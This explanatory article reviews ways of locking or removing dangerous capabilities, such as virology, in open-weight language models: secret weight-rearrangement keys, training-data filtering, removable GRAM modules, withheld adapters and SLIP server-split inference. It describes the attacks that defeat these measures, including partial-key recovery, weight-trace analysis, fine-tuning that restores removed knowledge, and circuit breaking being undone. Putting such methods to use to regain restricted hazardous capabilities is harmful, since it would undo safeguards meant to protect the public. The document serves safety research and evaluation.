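After 100 passes through the 4,800 available texts, the model recalled none of the other half. Two comparison models that had never seen any biographies also recalled none of it, and all three learned the attacker's half at about the same speed. The attack used roughly seven GPU-hours, judging by how long the private training took.

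The comparison models make this a better test than most in the field. El Feghali and colleagues contrast the result with password-locked models, where a modest amount of data breaks the lock. But Greenblatt and colleagues locked skills, and a model can learn from one good example of code what sort of answer to give on every other problem. El Feghali and colleagues used biographies of invented people, where knowing one person's hobby doesn't help a model work out another's. A fair comparison would put the same biographies behind a password and attack them in the same way.

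For a skill such as Spanish, the test would have to measure whether a TLM with hidden Spanish learns the language from fewer examples than a model without it. El Feghali and colleagues don't report this comparison for Spanish or for following instructions.

The second attacker knew some share of the key, from 5% to 100% of the correct swaps. Each share was tested with 100 random selections of those swaps. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply.

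They say the key behaves more like a cryptographic secret than a soft control. An incomplete key is almost useless by itself, but the strength of a secret also depends on how hard it is to work out the rest. Someone who knows 115 bits of a 128-bit encryption key can't read the message, yet has only 8,192 possibilities left to try. The test didn't measure how much effort it takes to complete a partial TLM key. Recall is also a coarse measure, since an answer is either right or wrong. A good cipher gives no sign that a guess is nearly correct, and nobody has shown that TLMs have this property.

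A third test was whether the weights themselves contain traces of the key. After private fine-tuning, the swappable neurons tended to have smaller weights than the rest. An attacker who knew how the key groups weights into units, and how many units it moves, could guess which ones it moves and be right about 54% of the time. If the key covers 5% of the units, random guesses would be right about 5% of the time, so the trace is strong.

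Knowing which units move removes part of the secret, but it does not reveal which ones trade places, and the number of possible pairings is still enormous. In the three-tier model, the best overall attack was correct 41% of the time. El Feghali and colleagues attribute the weaker trace to the repeated fine-tuning. However, that run also left out the small penalty on the swappable weights, and the penalty may have caused some of the trace in the other models.

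They acknowledge that they tried only three attacks and have no proof of security. Attackers with a lot of computing power could search for the key more systematically or analyse the model's internal state. Related defences have failed against such attackers. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on image models that were also protected by a secret rearrangement of weights. The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the rearrangement in all six cases. The protection worked differently from a TLM, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a huge number of possible arrangements is not enough to keep one secret.

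Li and Kim argue that people should treat hidden behaviours with secret triggers as "not secure by default" until they pass a standard set of tests. They wrote about secrets in the prompt, and published a month before the TLM paper, but their standard suits TLMs too. One test is persistence, meaning whether the mechanism survives further training. It is not yet known whether a TLM's key still works after fine-tuning. A hospital might download the public model, fine-tune it on its own records and later receive a key. The key would then rearrange weights that had changed since the developer trained them, and the result may not be a working model.

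### Larger models and real hazards

The largest TLM has 650 million weights, less than half as many as the Qwen3 model on which Vanagas and colleagues tested their profiles. El Feghali and colleagues argue that this scale is right for isolating the mechanism, because it let them train many versions and compare them under controlled conditions. That is a fair defence of the experiments, but it doesn't support the phrase "without risks", which their paper's title applies to open-weight models. They themselves call the work a first step.

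A larger model could make the scheme more or less secure. It has more units to rearrange and so more possible keys. But it might also be better at using private information that remains in the public arrangement, or its key might be easier to find by analysing its internal state. El Feghali and colleagues say that larger models may leak in new ways.

Dangerous knowledge may also behave differently from invented biographies. Advanced virology is partly facts and partly skill in applying general biology, which the public model would have. An attacker might need only a few missing facts from the keyed side, and could check guesses against published papers. None of the experiments uses a private subject that overlaps this much with the public model's knowledge.

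McGill-NLP has published TLMs in eight sizes, from about 20 to 650 million weights, which outside researchers can use for stronger tests. The card for the 70M model describes an ordinary counterpart for comparison, and the model's key comes in the same download as the weights. Publishing the key lets researchers check whether an attack has found the right swaps, and it is harmless here because the model has learned only public web text.

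### When a key leaks

Even if nobody can work out the key from the weights, somebody who has it may share it. The projected key for a model with 100 billion weights is 266 KiB, small enough to email. If developers generated keys from a short password, as in TrojanNet, a user could read the password out over the telephone. An authorised user could also apply the key, save the result and pass it on as an ordinary model file that needs no key.

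A customer who loses authorisation still has the weights and the key, and can keep using them. If the key becomes public or a researcher discovers a better attack, everyone who has ever downloaded the weights gets the restricted capability, even if they downloaded them years earlier.

The developer can't fix this with a new key. A finished model works only with the rearrangement it was trained for, so changing the key appears to require a new pretraining run. A developer might train spare keys into the model in advance, as in the three-tier version, and use them for later releases, but the old key would still work on copies already in circulation.

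All the authorised users of a tier also share one key, so a leaked key doesn't identify who leaked it. Giving each user a personal key would mean training the model to work in a separate arrangement for each of them. The largest number of arrangements tried so far is four, including the public one.

The provider could avoid handing out keys by running the keyed model itself and giving authorised users access through an API, which it could revoke in the usual way. But it would then have no reason to put the restricted capability in the public file, since it could keep a separately fine-tuned model on its own servers and release weights that never contained the private material. A TLM is useful mainly when authorised users have to run the restricted model on their own machines, and then the provider has to trust each of them with a secret it can't take back. El Feghali and colleagues say that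 real deployments will need careful key management, but they don't propose a way to revoke a key.

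## Leaving part of the model out of the release

With rank control or a secret key, anyone who downloads the complete weights also downloads the restricted capability. A developer can avoid this by publishing weights that never held the capability, or by deleting the part that holds it before release. No setting or key can then switch the capability on, so anyone who wants it has to train the model on the subject. How well this protects the capability depends on how much text, computing time and skill that training requires.

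### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a subject out of the weights is to remove it from the text the model learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to test this, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered out dangerous biology in up to two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searched the training data for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main collection.
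2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The stronger filter skipped the second stage, the classifier, and removed every document the word search had flagged. The weaker filter used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

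They also found a flaw in the usual test, the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so a model can score far above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

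On the first test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles the internal state when the model processes harmful text. On the second test, the filtered models scored at chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no net loss of ability outside biology.

### How much fine-tuning a filtered model withstands

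O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. Circuit breaking had looked as good as filtering before the fine-tuning, but it had evidently only hidden the knowledge.

They then fine-tuned the models on the biology documents themselves, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, and lasted more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training.

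A filtered model is also the baseline that a fair release test needs, because anything it gains from fine-tuning is new learning. Its resistance to fine-tuning is therefore roughly the best that any method of deleting knowledge could achieve.

Even so, the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make. The text would be easier to get once somebody shared a ready-made collection.

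The filtered models also did well on 1,000 biology questions when the prompt included the scientific abstract that held the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. Going further by training on deliberately false biology also failed, and often raised the models' scores.

They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training text, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive replies, which a model can learn from almost any part of it.

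O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider with an API could let requests from vetted users who need the subject draw on a database of the missing material. A developer who wants some users to have the knowledge in the weights needs either a second model or a removable part of the model.

### A module for each subject

Roland and colleagues build such removable parts into the model during its original training. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Every MLP in the transformer gets several small extra MLPs beside it, one for each restricted subject. The original MLP, the core, always runs. With x as the input, the layer computes

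output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …,

where each m is 1 if that subject is on and 0 if it is off.

If the core outputs (2, 1) and the virology module outputs (0, 3), the layer outputs (2, 4) with virology on and (2, 1) with it off. Each subject's module has a small MLP in every layer, so switching off virology means switching off all of its MLPs.

Labels on the training text determine which weights are used. For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, without the other modules. The training step always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so virology knowledge collects in the virology module.

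Every batch of general text trains the core, and a fixed share of these batches also trains one module chosen at random. Without this step, the modules would never train on general text, and turning one on would disturb the model's ordinary writing.

A provider deletes a subject by setting its m to 0. A developer releasing the model can instead leave the module's weights out of the file. The rest of the network still runs because the module only adds to the core's output.

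### Measuring what deletion removes

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the text and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. The compute ratio is the share of that training the ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's loss. For example, if the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached a certain loss on virology after 6,000, a tested model with the same loss has a ratio of 0.6.

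A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean the model has 60% of the virology knowledge. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can be a large difference in steps. If loss were proportional to steps⁻⁰·¹, a ratio of 0.6 would correspond to a loss only about 5% higher. General English and general science also help predict a virology paper, so even a model that has never read one gets a ratio well above zero, which makes a filtered model the useful comparison.

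The first experiment used two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including encounters with aliens, their own modules. They then tested how well the model recovered a removed topic after 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 short passages about it.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
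| Filtering, one model per version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering give almost the same results, including after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the filtered models' scores from 0.78 to 0.87 on topics they had never seen, so a rise of this size can happen without hidden knowledge. MaxEnt recovered nearly 90% of the score it had lost relative to the ordinary model, while GRAM and filtering recovered about 40%. The adapters scored low on removed topics partly because they are weaker models overall, since they also did worst on general stories.

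In one sample, the model was given a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside. It wrote about an alien when its alien module was on and about tiny robots in the fields when the module was off.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code

The second experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a private codebase. Each subject had about 40 million tokens and a module of 49 million weights.

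With only the virology module on, the model's ratio for virology was about 0.98, almost the level of the ordinary model. With the modules off, the model did about as badly on the restricted subjects as filtered models did. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions tested, while GRAM needed one.

Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM again resisted about as well as filtering, and MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The attacker in this test had very little text compared with O'Brien and colleagues, who used roughly 300 times as much distinct text against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say that a larger fine-tuning budget should partly restore the removed capability even in a filtered model, but they don't measure how a GRAM model without its modules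 would compare at that budget.

That comparison matters because the core of a GRAM model has learned from the restricted text. In this experiment, half of the batches on restricted subjects also updated the shared weights, which a public release would include. The children's stories show what this can do:

| Share of restricted batches that update the shared weights | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
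|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If every batch updates the shared weights, the model is better at everything, but fine-tuning can restore most of what deleting a module removes. A developer planning a release would want only a small share of batches to update the shared weights, and would have to accept a somewhat weaker model. Roland and colleagues suggest that deleting modules could allow releases with "purely beneficial capabilities", which is too strong for a method that depends on this trade-off. They acknowledge that subjects can overlap too much to separate cleanly.

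### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. General ability stayed close to that of the ordinary model, while the gap on removed subjects widened with size. They attribute this to small models mostly learning general language, which helps with every subject, while larger ones gain more from specialised text. GRAM performed much like filtering at every size, though the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

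Larger models also recovered less of the removed subjects, but the attack used half a million tokens at every model size. That was about 22% of the virology text in the smallest model's training data and about 0.2% of that in the largest's. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this. An attacker who wants to restore a large model's virology knowledge would presumably collect more text.

The gap is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, bigger models are still better at the subjects they are supposed to lack. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to give useful help with a pathogen, can't assume that deleting a larger model's modules will be enough.

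GRAM was clearly better than filtering at removing restricted subjects when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this with a model of 400 million weights by hiding the labels of half the training text. Filtering kept all of that half as general text, including the restricted material, and the resulting ratio on removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM trained on the same half with every module switched on and reached 0.60, though its general ability was slightly lower (0.96, against 0.99 for filtering).

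Roland and colleagues think that once labelled examples have made a module good at a subject such as virology, the module also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. If this holds up, it could be important in practice, because nobody can label a web-sized collection perfectly. But the experiment removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly. The researchers list such errors as an open question.

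### Modules compared with ranks

A rank profile weakens a subject by lowering the rank of matrices that other subjects also use, so the biology profile for Qwen3 suppressed chemistry too. GRAM uses labels to separate subjects before the model learns them. Its four modules can each be on or off, which gives 16 combinations, and the model did as well on virology with all four on as with only the virology module on.

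A module is designed to be on or off, whereas a matrix's rank can be set to hundreds of values. A provider can still give partial access to a module by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised this number, performance on the module's subject rose smoothly and general performance stayed the same. This method limits access only while the provider runs the model, because someone who received a module at half strength could double its output. Reducing the rank still limits access after release, because the recipient doesn't have the factors that were left out.

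GRAM's main drawback is that a developer must choose the subjects before training begins. By contrast, nested factors can go into a finished model, and a provider can search for a new profile later. If a GRAM model learned cybersecurity as general text and the subject later turned out to be dangerous, there would be no module to delete.

Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and that training could weaken the separation between modules. Their tests also measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can help with a dangerous task.

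### Withheld adapters and experts

A simpler way to divide a model is to train it on filtered text, publish it, and train a separate LoRA adapter on each restricted subject. The public weights are then never trained on the restricted text, provided the filter catches it.

In the experiment on the four real subjects, adapters did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues also built GRAM modules as adapters, and adapters as small MLPs. The form made little difference, so the results depended mainly on how and when the restricted text entered training. Adapters did worse when several were on at once, and when labels were missing, filtering let restricted text into the public part. Adapters may also lack the capacity to learn a subject from a very large body of text. For a developer with good labels who mainly cares about a safe release, a withheld adapter still looks like the better choice,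 because it is simpler and keeps the restricted text away from the shared weights.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar idea to larger parts. It uses a mixture of experts, where each layer has several MLPs and a router that sends each token to some of them. Each data owner trains an expert on its own private data, and the developers then combine these experts with one trained on public data. Anyone running the model can leave an expert out without retraining.

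The largest version has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active at a time. Across 31 tests, adding the private experts improved on the public one by an average of 41% in relative terms. The model was designed to respect data licences and permissions, so these results show that the parts combine well, but they don't show how hard it would be to replace a missing expert.

An approved laboratory can receive a module, adapter or expert as a file and run it on its own machines. If the laboratory leaks the file, anyone with the public weights can add it to the model, just as they could use a leaked key.

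### Keeping the most important factors on a server

The developer can keep the missing part on its own server and use it to help compute every answer. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for companies that want to run models cheaply on customers' devices without letting anyone steal them. It splits selected matrices by SVD. The server keeps the largest terms, and the device gets the other terms and all the unsplit matrices.

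This is the reverse of publishing the lower levels of a nested model, which releases the first factors and withholds the last. Withholding very few terms is enough to make the device's part useless. In Llama 2, Phi-2 and GPT-2, removing fewer than ten terms from one matrix in a single block could raise perplexity from around 10 into the thousands, depending on the type of matrix.

For example, a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) can be split between a server and a device. The server keeps the larger term, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and the device gets the smaller one, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 0), the server computes (2, 2), the device computes (1, −1), and their sum is the correct output, (3, 1).

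If the server sent its internal vectors openly, the device could eventually work out the missing weights from them. The server therefore disguises each vector:

1. In advance, it picks a random mask, say (5, 7), and computes what the device's term would do to it, which is (−2, 2).
2. It adds the mask to the input and sends (6, 7).
3. The device applies its term and returns (−1, 1).
4. The server subtracts (−2, 2) to get (1, −1), then adds its own (2, 2).

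The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so the masked vector is equally likely to take any value and reveals nothing about the original.

The mask has to be new each time, and preparing it takes the same multiplication that the device later performs. The server therefore still does that work for the split matrices, but in advance. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computation. The saving comes from the matrices that run entirely on the device, and from doing the preparation when the server is idle.

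*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, gives fuller proofs. It shows that a device that follows the rules learns nothing from the exchanges beyond the model's input and output and the part of the weights it holds. It also shows that a device that returns false results has only a negligible chance of making the server accept a wrong answer.

Both sets of proofs assume that the split is safe, meaning that the device's weights help a thief no more than ordinary query access would. Refael and colleagues present this assumption as a hypothesis, and it matters most for a release.

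Their evidence for it is limited. They fine-tuned the exposed part of Phi-2 on the Alpaca instructions for ten epochs. Every version started at random performance and recovered less when the server kept more of the computation. Alpaca is a small dataset, so the test doesn't show what a thief with far more text could restore. Repairing the exposed part may also be easier than teaching a filtered model, since the exposed part still contains most of the original weights.

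*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes an attack on a related defence, ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak gives the user's processor secretly rearranged weights, while protected hardware holds the secret for undoing the rearrangement. The attack reconstructed the weights without querying the model or using any training data, though it relied on the protected model having started from a public one. It doesn't apply directly to SLIP, which doesn't send its most important terms to the device in any form. But if a company fine-tuned a public model and then split it, the public version would already contain a close approximation of the missing terms.

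SLIP also protects the whole model rather than a chosen subject. Every customer the server accepts gets the model's full ability, including in virology, so the provider still needs a filter or a capability level to restrict a particular subject.

### What users need, and what remains open

| Method | What the public receives | What full access requires | Open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | A complete model without the subject | A different model, or outside documents | Yes |
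| GRAM with modules deleted | A complete model without the subject's module | The module, as a file or through an API | Yes, for the core |
| Withheld adapter or expert | A complete model without the added part | The added part, as a file or through an API | Yes, for the public part |
| SLIP | Weights that are nearly useless alone | A connection to the provider for every token | No |

The first three methods keep the usual benefits of open weights. With SLIP, the provider sees the user's input, and each new token needs at least one exchange for every split layer. A 200-token reply from a model with ten split layers takes at least 2,000 exchanges. Outside researchers can inspect the weights on the device but can't run the model without permission.

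The provider can still cut off a customer by refusing to serve their account, because the weights on the customer's device do not make a working model without the server.
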